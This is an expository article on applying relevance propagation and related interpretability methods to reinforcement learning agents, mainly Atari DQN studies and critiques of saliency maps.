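# Relevance propagation, activation patching and sparse autoencoders in reinforcement learning agents

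## What a trained policy is, and what the three methods ask of it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent receives a numerical reward that depends on how things turn out, rather than being shown the right decision at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Such agents play Atari games, chess and Go, and control robots. When a neural network makes the decisions, it follows rules that were learned in training and are spread across thousands or millions of numerical weights, not written by a programmer. Interpretability is the study of what such networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. Researchers developed three of its methods, relevance propagation, activation patching and sparse autoencoders, mainly on networks that label images or predict text, and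 have since applied them to agents.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, often zero, and moves to a new state. The state is the whole situation, but the agent may observe only part of it, as when a robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

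Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Five cells stand in a column, and the agent can move up or down from any of the three inner cells. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent enters the bottom cell and with no reward if it enters the top cell. A discount factor multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. From the middle cell, the quickest route to the reward is two moves down, so moving down is worth 0.9. Moving up first adds two moves, so it is worth 0.9 cubed, or about 0.73.

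These numbers are Q-values. A Q-value is a network's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and in so small a world the exact figures are easy to compute. The value of a state is its expected future reward under the policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the state's value. For an agent that always moves down, the figures are these:

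| Cell | Q-value of up | Q-value of down | Value of the cell | Advantage of up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Middle | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| Lower | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.19 |

Without the discount, both moves from the middle cell would have a Q-value of 1, because the agent can reach the goal eventually either way. The agent would then have no reason to take the shorter route.

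In Q-learning, the network outputs a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Other methods train a network to output the action, or a probability for each action, directly. Actor-critic methods train two functions together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value or the advantage. According to *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), the critic typically helps train the actor and generally plays no part in decisions. An explanation of the critic's output therefore accounts for a forecast, and the reasons for that forecast may differ from the reasons for the agent's choice of action.

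### Inside the network

An activation is the number that a unit in the network produces for one input. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, arrange their units in channels. Each channel is a grid of activations produced by passing the same small filter over every part of the image, so positions in the grid correspond to positions in the image. If the filter responds to a ball, the channel's activations are high where the ball is.

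Some agents need memory. The simplest way to provide it is to feed the network the last few observations at once, but this loses anything older. A recurrent network instead carries a set of activations, called its recurrent state, from one time step to the next and updates it with each new observation.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, treats its input as a row of positions. In a language model, each position holds a word or part of one, and in a network that plays a board game, it can hold a square. Each position has a residual stream, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the stream at any layer as the encoded input plus the sum of everything earlier components have added. Because these contributions are summed, it is fairly easy to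 single out one component's contribution. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions.

Work on all these networks often uses linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations, such as how many rooks remain on a chessboard. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 overview, explains that the classifier has too little capacity to compute the answer itself, so if it succeeds, the activations must already represent the information. A probe alone cannot show whether the network uses that information.

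In ablation, the researcher sets chosen activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and looks at what the network does without them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also counts replacing them with random values, or with values from another input, as ablation.

### The three methods and their history

Researchers use relevance propagation to find out which inputs contributed most to an output score. The method divides the score backward, layer by layer, among the inputs. For image inputs, the result is a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image mattered.

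Researchers use activation patching to find which internal values changed the choice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual form, in which the researcher overwrites some activations in one run with stored activations from a run on a different input and observes how the output changes.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the policy network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use it to find which features make up those activations. A feature is a direction in activation space and may or may not match a human concept.

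Relevance propagation is the oldest of the three methods. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), and by 2017 *What is relevant in a text document?* had applied it to programs that sort texts by topic. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied it to agents, using networks that play Atari Pinball and Breakout. It was applied to large language models later. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to a transformer a few months after the Atari work, but only to score attention heads, and did not propagate relevance back to the input. Transformers contain products and normalisation steps that the older rules did not cover, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based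 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) dates the main extensions to 2022 and 2024.

The other two methods moved in the opposite direction. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) cites work that used patching on language models to study bias in 2020, factual associations in 2022, and circuits (groups of components that together produce one behaviour) in 2023. Sparse autoencoders build on decades of research into sparse coding, but they too became a standard tool through language models, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

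Interpretability work on agents came later. In early 2023 Neel Nanda, a specialist in language models, listed open problems in *200 COP in MI*. He named two main papers that had tried to reverse-engineer reinforcement learning systems, and warned that he did not know the field well. About a year later, the *Post-Hoc Approaches* overview cited work that traced behaviour to particular components in Go and chess networks. Robots lagged further behind, and *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) still found relatively little interpretability work on them. Many agents use convolutional or recurrent networks. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described large-scale studies of features and circuits in modern convolutional networks as limited, and listed basic questions about recurrent networks that work on transformers had not addressed.

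### What changes when the network is a policy

*PatchLens* (2026) describes a patching experiment on a language model. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter copies activations from the first run into the second and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". There is a right answer and an obvious competitor, and studies of circuits often report the right answer's score minus the competitor's.

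A policy's outputs come with no labelled correct answers. They may be a probability for each joystick move, a Q-value for each move or, on a robot, a list of continuous joint commands. A critic outputs a single estimate of value. Each kind of output needs its own measure, and the choice of measure affects the explanation. In the middle cell of the column, moving down scores 0.90 and moving up scores 0.73. Most of each score reflects how near the goal is, and only the difference of 0.17 bears on the decision. A researcher who wants to know why the agent moved down has to divide that difference among the inputs, because dividing the 0.90 would mostly explain why the situation is good.

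Actions also change what the agent observes next. Suppose an altered activation makes the agent move up once, after which the policy runs as normal. In the middle cell, this mistake adds two steps but the agent still gets the reward, whereas in the upper cell it ends the episode with no reward. Both interventions flip one action, so they look the same when measured on that step, but over the episode the first lowers the return by 0.17 and the second by 0.81. If the alteration stays in place, its small effects can also add up and take the agent somewhere it would never have gone otherwise. The stronger experiments therefore include a closed-loop test, in which the altered agent acts for a whole episode and each action changes what it sees next. This test matters most for steering, which means changing activations while the agent runs to change its behavior.

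Agents differ from language models in degree, since a language model's output also becomes part of its later input. But most current methods for finding circuits explain one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved problem. For an agent, behaviour that unfolds over many steps is usually what one wants to explain.

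An agent's recorded activations usually come from its own episodes, whereas a language model's text exists before the model reads it. A good agent that starts in the middle cell never enters the upper one, so recordings of its play would contain no examples from which a sparse autoencoder could learn a feature for the danger there. A steered agent may still enter such states. Training adds another difficulty. Nanda pointed out that there is no fixed body of data to learn, and that whether an action is a good idea depends on what the agent will do later. He advised starting with two inputs that are nearly alike but lead to importantly different actions, and patching between them. This is easier on a game board, where one can move a single piece, than with a camera image.

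Reinforcement learning agents take more varied inputs than language models do. A person can compare a saliency map over an Atari screen with the game, but a map over joint angles and velocities is a row of numbers, and few people have an intuition for whether the speed of an elbow should matter. Saliency maps over images can also mislead. *Post-Hoc Approaches* cites studies in which saliency maps gave wrong accounts of agents' behaviour, and recommends using the maps to form hypotheses that other methods then test.

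In a recurrent policy, the cause of an action may lie many steps back and leave no trace in the current observation, so a method applied only to the current input will miss it. A change to the recurrent state also carries into later steps, where it may persist or fade as new observations arrive. Barez and colleagues leave open the question of how to trace causes across updates to the recurrent state.

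### The case for studying agents as they are

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for applying these methods despite the difficulties and extending them to groups of agents that learn together. They use "direct interpretability" to mean explanations that come from the trained network itself, without changing its architecture. The main alternatives are to build agents out of parts that people can read, or to train a readable copy of a finished network, such as a decision tree. They object that readable designs often perform worse and adapt poorly to complex tasks, and that copying is resource-intensive. Both problems get worse with several agents.

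Their list of uses includes both things researchers had already done and ideas nobody had tested experimentally, and they call the research directions they map "speculative".

| Aim | Tool | Standing in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Find habits that rest on a spurious cue | Relevance propagation, with automatic grouping of the maps | In use: Lapuschkin and colleagues |
| Follow which concepts a network acquires | Linear probes | In use on the chess program AlphaZero; an idea for groups |
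| Turn an agent towards another goal | Steering | In use on a single agent; an idea for making swarms cooperate |
| Group agents with similar roles | Sparse autoencoders or related methods, on the network that combines the agents' values | An idea |
| Divide credit for a team's reward | Relevance propagation with new rules | An idea |
| Separate the actor from the critic in a shared network | Automated search for circuits | An idea |

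The proposal about credit shows how much work remains. The standard way to divide a team's reward is by Shapley values, a formula from game theory that averages each member's contribution over all possible line-ups and can take a lot of computation. Relevance propagation might take less, since it already divides one number among many inputs. But the shares can add up to the right total and still be wrong. When Bach and colleagues introduced the method, they noted that many different ways of dividing relevance among pixels meet this requirement, and that some of them are meaningless. Rules for dividing credit among agents would need their own justification, which Poupart and colleagues do not provide.

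Researchers acknowledge that explanations of a network made after the fact are hard to verify, because nobody has a true explanation to compare them with. Some published methods have produced convincing illusions. Researchers have therefore asked for standard evaluations, including tests on situations unlike those in training. Agents have one advantage, which is that a researcher can test an explanation by watching how the agent behaves. For example, a claim that some internal value makes an agent head for the exit implies a prediction about where the agent will go if that value is changed, and a researcher can change the value and run the agent to check.

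## Relevance propagation in Atari Q-networks

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation to agents that use the deep Q-network (DQN), a design that a DeepMind team published in 2015 for playing Atari games from the screen. The DQN suits the method well because its input is an image, so the result is a map that can be laid over the game. Each possible action also has its own output neuron, which holds that action's Q-value.

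The network's input is the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Three convolutional layers process the frames, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer below. All neurons except the outputs replace negative results with zero. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and the four outputs stand for moving left, moving right, pressing the fire button and doing nothing. The agent repeats each action it chooses for four frames.

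### From a Q-value back to the screen

Relevance propagation starts at the output neuron for the chosen action. If that action's Q-value is 8, its neuron gets a relevance of 8 and the other outputs get 0. The method divides the 8 among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels.

The size of each share depends on what the neuron received when the network computed the Q-value. Input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, which is the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. In the simplest rule, neuron j hands back its relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions, and neuron i adds up what it gets from all the neurons it feeds:

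Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose one hidden neuron holds 6 of the 8 and another holds 2, and both have the same two pixels as inputs. If the left pixel supplied two thirds of the first neuron's input and half of the second's, the left pixel receives 4 + 1 = 5 and the right pixel receives 2 + 1 = 3, so the total is still 8. Each neuron passes all its relevance back to its inputs, so every layer has the same total, and the pixels' relevances add up to the Q-value. Researchers call this property conservation.

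Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) that a map giving the whole score to the first pixel would still conserve the score. Whether a map is informative therefore depends on the rule for dividing relevance.

The simple rule breaks down when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The alpha-beta rule avoids this by treating the two signs separately. It distributes α times the neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and −β times among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which counts only positive contributions. The table applies all three rules to a neuron with a relevance of 8 and three inputs.

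| Rule | Contributions 3, 1, −2 | Contributions 3, 1, −3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to all contributions | 12, 4, −8 | 240, 80, −312 |
| Alpha-beta with α = 2, β = 1 | 12, 4, −8 | 12, 4, −8 |
| z+ | 6, 2, 0 | 6, 2, 0 |

Every triple adds up to 8, but the explanations differ. The alpha-beta version shows that the third input worked against the result, whereas the z+ version gives it zero, the same as an input that was switched off. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, report that α = 2 and β = 1 give sharp maps for many networks, but that no single rule suits every model and dataset. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still treats the choice of rule for each layer as one that researchers should justify.

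Montavon and colleagues offer one kind of justification by treating a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs and looking for a nearby set of input values where that function is zero. Each input then gets credit for its part in the change in relevance from that reference point to the actual values. The reference point has to be a possible input, so the rule depends on which values the inputs can take. For activations that cannot be negative, as in the hidden layers of a DQN, the derivation gives the z+ rule.

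### Black pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the z+ rule in every layer of the network except the bottom one, which takes the screen as input. A black pixel has the value 0, so its contribution is 0 whatever the weight, and under the z+ rule it can never receive relevance. Most of a Breakout screen is black, and this empty space also matters to the game because the ball can get through a gap in the wall.

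For the step from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, they therefore used the w² rule, which divides relevance by the squares of the weights and leaves the pixel values out:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ²) Rⱼ

For example, suppose a neuron with a relevance of 9 receives input from three pixels, with brightness 1, 0 and 0.5 and weights 2, 2 and 1. Multiplying brightness by weight gives contributions of 2, 0 and 0.5, so the z+ rule assigns the pixels relevances of 7.2, 0 and 1.8. The w² rule uses only the squared weights and assigns them 4, 4 and 1, so the black pixel gets as much relevance as the white one.

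The drawback is that each neuron now divides its relevance among its pixels in the same proportions whatever they show, and only the total changes from screen to screen. The first-layer filters cover 8 by 8 pixels, so the map is blurred at roughly that scale. Montavon and colleagues saw this blur when they trained a small network to detect a handwritten digit beside a distracting one. The w² maps highlighted the right digit but did not line up exactly with its strokes. They got better alignment with the zᴮ rule, which uses the darkest and brightest possible pixel values. For pixels between 0 and 1, this rule gives a black pixel relevance only where the weight is negative, which is where the filter responds to darkness. It might have been the better choice for Atari, but Lapuschkin and colleagues list only the w² rule and a flat rule, which divides relevance equally, for the bottom layers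 of their agents.

### Ball, paddle and tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues drew each map by summing the relevance over the four input frames and dividing every pixel by the largest value. Colours are therefore comparable only within a map, and the maps do not show the size of the Q-value.

Early in a game of Breakout, nearly all of the trained network's relevance was on the ball. The paddle received some only briefly, when the ball was coming down close to it. Later the agent aimed at the leftmost column of bricks until it had cut a vertical tunnel through the wall, and relevance was concentrated on both the ball and the tunnel. Once the ball was through, it could bounce above the wall and score quickly without the paddle. A patch of relevance then stayed above the bricks even while the ball was below them.

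The researchers also measured when these patterns appeared in training. They trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a copy of each network after every epoch. They then had a fully trained network play 2,000 frames and used 500 early and 500 late frames to test every saved copy. For each object, they divided the relevance per pixel on the object by the average relevance per pixel in the whole frame. An object that fills 1% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance has a score of 10.

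The ball's relevance score rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well. The paddle's score followed a few epochs later. The networks began digging tunnels after about 40 epochs, and the tunnel's relevance score rose until about the 80th epoch, then levelled off. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain this order by how directly each object is linked to points. The ball's position predicts a change in points within a few frames, but the paddle matters only because it keeps the ball in play for later points, and a tunnel leads to points even later.

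The researchers showed every copy the same screens, which makes the copies comparable, but the early ones had rarely reached those situations in their own play. The tunnel curve also depends on the choice of rule. The researchers defined the tunnel as the cleared pixels in the outer columns of the wall. These pixels are black, so the z+ rule in the bottom layer would have given the tunnel a score of exactly zero at every stage of training. With the w² rule, some of the relevance assigned to the tunnel may belong to neighbouring bricks or to a ball inside the gap.

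A comparison of architectures makes it unlikely that spillover explains the whole curve. A smaller network had the same three convolutional layers as the standard design, and so the same blur, but only one fully connected layer. Its relevance settled on the ball and the paddle very early and never moved to the tunnel. It also played worse, returning the ball about three times in four. In another network, with one convolutional layer fewer than the standard design, relevance took about five epochs longer to reach the ball and the paddle, but the tunnel score ended up higher.

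The researchers also varied the size of the replay memory, which stores the past game situations the agent learns from. The standard memory held a million situations. With 50,000, relevance moved to the tunnel earlier and more gradually, and less of it ended up there. With five million, the change came later and more abruptly. The researchers suggest that a large memory stays full of unskilled early games for a long time, while a small one holds too few examples of late play. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most saliency work on agents as exploratory and credits the Breakout study with quantifying the change over training.

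Gradient maps of the same networks differed from the relevance maps. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Samek and colleagues explain the difference with a classifier that adds up weighted inputs. The relevance of an input is its value times its weight, while the gradient method returns the squared weight, whatever the input's value. In Breakout, gradient maps were strongest around the ball rather than on it, in places where a ball would have changed the Q-values most, and they did not respond to the tunnel at all. Lapuschkin and colleagues regard the relevance maps as clearer, but the two methods measure different things. The w² rule also makes the last step of a relevance map somewhat like a gradient map, since both use squared weights and ignore pixel values.

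### The lost ball and the pinball table

When the trained Breakout agent lost a ball late in the game, it often failed to press the fire button to get a new one unless the paddle was near the centre. In one recorded game where the agent got stuck this way, the relevance on the paddle peaked about ten time steps before the deadlock, as the agent moved right to meet the falling ball. There was a smaller peak as the ball went past. The relevance on the paddle then dropped to almost nothing, and the agent kept choosing to move right.

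The paddle was already against the right edge, so the screen did not change. The network's Q-values depend only on its four input frames, so it would have kept choosing "right" forever. The agent normally took a random action 10% of the time, and eventually one of these would press the fire button.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training examples with an almost empty wall. This is plausible, since the same agent started new balls earlier in the game, but they did not test it by training an agent on more such screens. The deadlock is visible from gameplay alone, but the maps also show that the paddle stopped contributing to the Q-value at about the same time, which may be a cause of the failure or just another symptom.

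In Video Pinball, the agent never used the flippers, the levers that keep the ball from draining out at the bottom. It steered the ball by nudging the table, but not enough to cause a "tilt", the penalty for shaking it too hard. First it moved the ball to a pipe at the top right and passed it through exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. During this phase, relevance lay on the ball, the pipe and a row of icons at the bottom of the screen that changed with each pass. After the fourth pass, relevance shifted from the icons to a pipe at the top left. The agent then bounced the ball through that pipe for as long as it could, scoring each time.

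The flippers received no noticeable relevance at any point. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that a person would need to watch many games to be sure that the agent was ignoring the flippers, whereas the maps made this obvious from one game. A log of button presses would also have shown that the agent never used the flippers, but the maps also suggest that the flippers did not affect the Q-value. The researchers could have checked this by painting the flippers out of the input and letting the agent play on, but they report no such test for either game.

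### Clever Hans and the clustering of maps

They did run tests of this kind on image classifiers, in the part of the study that its title refers to. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching the reactions of the people around him. In machine learning, a Clever Hans strategy gets the right answers by relying on a cue that happens to accompany them.

One classifier in the study, built with an older technique called Fisher vectors, recognised horses in a standard set of photographs about as well as a deep neural network did. Its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others, was 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for the deep network. But the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag from the same website. When the researchers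 erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output.

Somebody had to look at the right maps to notice this, and nobody can look at thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups. It works as follows:

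1. Compute a relevance map for every input and shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
2. Link each map to the few others that it most resembles.
3. Write the links as a matrix, the graph Laplacian, and compute its eigenvalues. Each completely separate group of maps produces one eigenvalue of exactly zero.
4. Since real groups usually touch, count the eigenvalues close to zero that come before the first big jump, assign the maps to that many groups, and let a person inspect examples from each.

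SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures: horses with riders, the wooden hurdles of show jumping, copyright tags in upright pictures, and copyright tags in wide pictures. It also showed that the deep network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain strips that the researchers had added at the edges to make the pictures square. They had missed this flaw when they looked through the maps by hand.

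They then applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of play from each Atari game. In Breakout, the maps fell into two or three groups. The largest covered the time when the wall was mostly intact, and a clearly separate one covered the end of the session, when the ball was above the wall. Pinball gave three groups, one for play at the right-hand pipe and two for the high and low positions of the ball at the left-hand pipe. Clustering the raw screens instead produced many small groups, so the relevance maps evidently filtered out much of the on-screen change that did not affect the Q-value. However, they analysed only one session per game, and SpRAy found nothing new in the games, unlike with the aeroplanes, because the groups matched phases that the researchers had already identified by eye.

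The Pinball agent differs somewhat from a Clever Hans classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag. The tag has nothing to do with horses, so the classifier will fail on photographs from other sources. Nudging the table does earn points in the Atari game, and Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that it is a clever way to maximise reward. The strategy would fail on a real pinball machine, or if someone changed the game to penalise nudging more strictly. If there is a fault, it lies in the difference between the game's rules and what its designers intended.

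### Following only the largest contribution

Relevance maps often highlight so much of the screen that it is hard to tell which parts mattered most. Huber, Schiller and André (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tried to make the maps more selective. They drew on research showing that people prefer explanations that give a few causes to ones that list them all.

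The argmax rule used by Huber and colleagues passes all of a neuron's relevance to the input that contributed most. In the earlier example, with contributions of 3, 1 and −2 and a relevance of 8, the shares are 8, 0 and 0, whereas the z+ rule gives 6, 2 and 0. Huber and colleagues use the argmax rule only between convolutional layers. They keep the z+ rule in the fully connected layers. They also use it for the step from the first convolutional layer to the screen, because passing each neuron's relevance to a single pixel would leave only a few scattered dots. With the z+ rule at that step, black pixels receive no relevance, so a finding like the Breakout tunnel could not have appeared in their maps.

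The argmax rule is also sensitive to near ties. If the two largest contributions are 3 and 2.9, the first input gets all the relevance, and a tiny change in the screen can shift it all to the second. The map doesn't show how close the two contributions were.

A simpler way to get a selective map is to use the z+ rule and show only the highest values. Huber and colleagues tried this with the top 42 values. In Space Invaders the result resembled their own map, but in Ms. Pacman the same cutoff removed the player's position. They object that each game would need its own threshold and that the remaining values no longer add up to the Q-value.

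### Dueling networks

Their second contribution dealt with a change in the agents themselves. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the upper part of the DQN into two streams. One stream outputs a single number S(s) for the state, and the other outputs a number A(s,a) for each action. The network then combines them:

Q(s,a) = S(s) + A(s,a) − mean A

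The mean is over all the actions in that state. Without it, the network could add any constant to S and subtract it from every A without changing any Q-value, so neither number would mean much by itself. Subtracting the mean fixes the constant by making S the average of the Q-values. This departs from the usual definition, in which the value of a state, for an agent that always takes the best action, is the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues accept the difference because subtracting the mean makes training more stable.

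None of the earlier rules covers this formula, so Huber and colleagues had to decide how to divide Q between the two streams. They treat A(s,a) minus the mean as the action's contribution. Following the idea of the z+ rule, they give each stream relevance in proportion to its contribution if that is positive, and none otherwise.

If S = 6 and three actions have advantages of 3, 1 and −1, the mean advantage is 1, so the best action contributes 3 − 1 = 2 and its Q-value is 6 + 2 = 8. The state stream receives a relevance of 6 and the action stream receives 2, which match their contributions, as they should.

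Huber and colleagues' formula for relevance propagation does not rule out negative values. They present the absence of negative values as a benefit of the method, because a map then contains only evidence for the chosen action. In the following table, the three advantages stay the same and only S changes.

| S | Q-value of the best action | Relevance for the state | Relevance for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
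| 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

When S is −4, only the action stream contributes positively, so it receives the whole Q-value of −2. The z+ rule preserves this sign as it propagates relevance to the input, so every pixel that supported the action gets negative or zero relevance. When S is −2, the Q-value is 0 and the map is empty. The best action is 2 above the average in every row, so the agent's reasons for preferring it need not have changed.

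This follows from the formula, but Huber and colleagues do not report seeing it. Their maps would be unaffected as long as S stayed positive, which is likely in games where the score only goes up. In Pong, a player loses a point whenever the opponent scores, and Wang and colleagues list an average result of −20.7 for random play, so we should expect negative values there. A plain DQN has the same problem whenever the Q-value of the chosen action is negative. Montavon and colleagues avoided it by assuming that the output is never negative, which makes sense for a score that measures how strongly an object is present, but not for a forecast of reward.

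Newer software automates some of the work of adapting the method to each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) propagates relevance through the record of operations that deep learning frameworks already keep for computing gradients. But someone still has to decide how to propagate relevance through a sum that contains both positive and negative terms.

### A good state or a good action

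Even when all the numbers are positive, a map of a Q-value mixes how good the state is with how good the action is, as in the column of cells. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that evaluations of such maps should account for this ambiguity.

In practice, the state's value usually makes up most of the Q-value. Wang and colleagues found that in Seaquest the best and second-best Q-values differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. When a relevance map divides up a Q-value of 15, about a quarter of one percent of it decides between the two best actions.

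Lapuschkin and colleagues found something similar in Breakout. In a fully trained network, the Q-values of the four actions were almost equal except in frames where a falling ball had reached the height at which the agent had to act. In all other frames, the map explains the network's forecast of the score but very little about its choice of action. This weakens their conclusion that the patch of relevance above the wall is a clear sign of the agent's strategy of keeping the ball there. The patch indicates that this region raises the score the network expects. Whether it also makes the agent steer the ball there depends on the differences between Q-values, which they did not map.

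Relevance could be propagated from the difference between two Q-values, because the last layer of a DQN only adds up weighted activations, and the difference is a weighted sum of the same activations. *Explain Your Move* (2019) pursues a related aim by changing parts of the input and looking for those that matter specifically to the action being explained. A dueling network already partly separates the value of the state from the advantage of each action. Wang and colleagues note that the advantage stream alone is enough to choose an action, and Huber and colleagues colour relevance from the state stream red and relevance from the advantage stream green.

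A relevance map made with the z+ rule could also leave out the reason for an action, because it shows only positive contributions to the chosen action's Q-value. For example, an agent may move left only because something dangerous is on the right. The danger lowers the Q-value of moving right but may add nothing to the Q-value of moving left, so the map could omit it.

### Enduro, Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders

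Huber and colleagues tested their rules on dueling networks they had trained on three games. They compared the z+ and argmax maps by eye, on one screen from each game, and left open whether the maps are faithful to the network or help people understand it.

In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars without hitting them. Earlier gradient maps by Wang and colleagues showed the state stream responding to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score, while the action stream responded mainly to cars directly in front. Huber and colleagues' z+ map highlighted the cars and the edges of the road, while their argmax map highlighted only the nearby cars. They take the argmax map's agreement with the gradient maps as support for the argmax rule, but the support is weak because the gradient maps came from another network and a similar but different moment in the game.

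In Ms. Pacman, the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, and DQN agents play it worse than people do. The z+ map covered a large part of the maze, while the argmax map concentrated on the area around the player. Huber and colleagues found it easier to see from the argmax map that the agent was about to move right. But they acknowledge that the z+ map may be more useful for finding out why the agent plays badly, because it shows that nearly every object on the screen affects the Q-value.

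In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens and can hide behind three obstacles. The argmax map highlighted the aliens on the outside of the formation, which the agent can hit, but not the obstacles. Huber and colleagues therefore hypothesized that good play does not require the obstacles. However, the z+ map of the same network on the same screen highlighted all three. The obstacles did contribute to the Q-value, but they were missing from the argmax map because the argmax rule keeps only the largest contribution at each neuron. Testing the hypothesis would require removing the obstacles from the game and checking whether an agent could still score as well.

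## Relevance tracked through training in Atari, Pong and a simulated arm

The hypothesis that a Space Invaders agent can do without the obstacles came with no test, as was typical of claims based on saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited common saliency methods for agents. Eleven of them used saliency maps as evidence, for a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence, and one of those experiments only produced more saliency maps.

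Atrey and colleagues then tested some interpretations of such maps, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects and change the display. One popular interpretation was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which compared maps from several stages of training, had taken brightness in the upper left corner of the critic's map as a sign that the agent was learning the value of tunnelling. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, the patch faded when the tunnel moved left and grew when the tunnel moved right. This rules out a general skill of aiming at tunnels, at least for their agent, but a tunnel may still have mattered where the agent usually dug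 it.

In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers replaced it with false scores, such as random numbers or one fixed number for the whole game. The agent's reward changed, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score over time stayed almost the same. How badly each false score would affect play could not be predicted from the map.

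### Maps that ignore the network

A second objection is that some saliency methods give results that do not depend on the network or its training data, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they compared a trained network's map with a map from a network of the same design with random weights. If the two look alike, the map cannot be showing what the network learned. They also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A person who sees the outline of a ball on such a map may conclude that the network uses the ball, when the map would have shown that outline whether or not it did.

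*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, among the methods that failed. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. Failing the test is therefore a reason for caution, but it may not rule out a method for every use.

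In the benchmark that also warned about the ambiguity of Q-values, Huber and colleagues applied these checks to DQN agents for four Atari games. They tested five perturbation methods, which cover or blur parts of the screen and measure how the output changes. They randomised each network's layers one after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps for 1,000 states per game. Most methods passed, but the main exception was the method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, whose maps depended little on the output layer's weights. This method combines the changes in all the actions' outputs, and the dependence rose sharply when the researchers counted only the chosen action.

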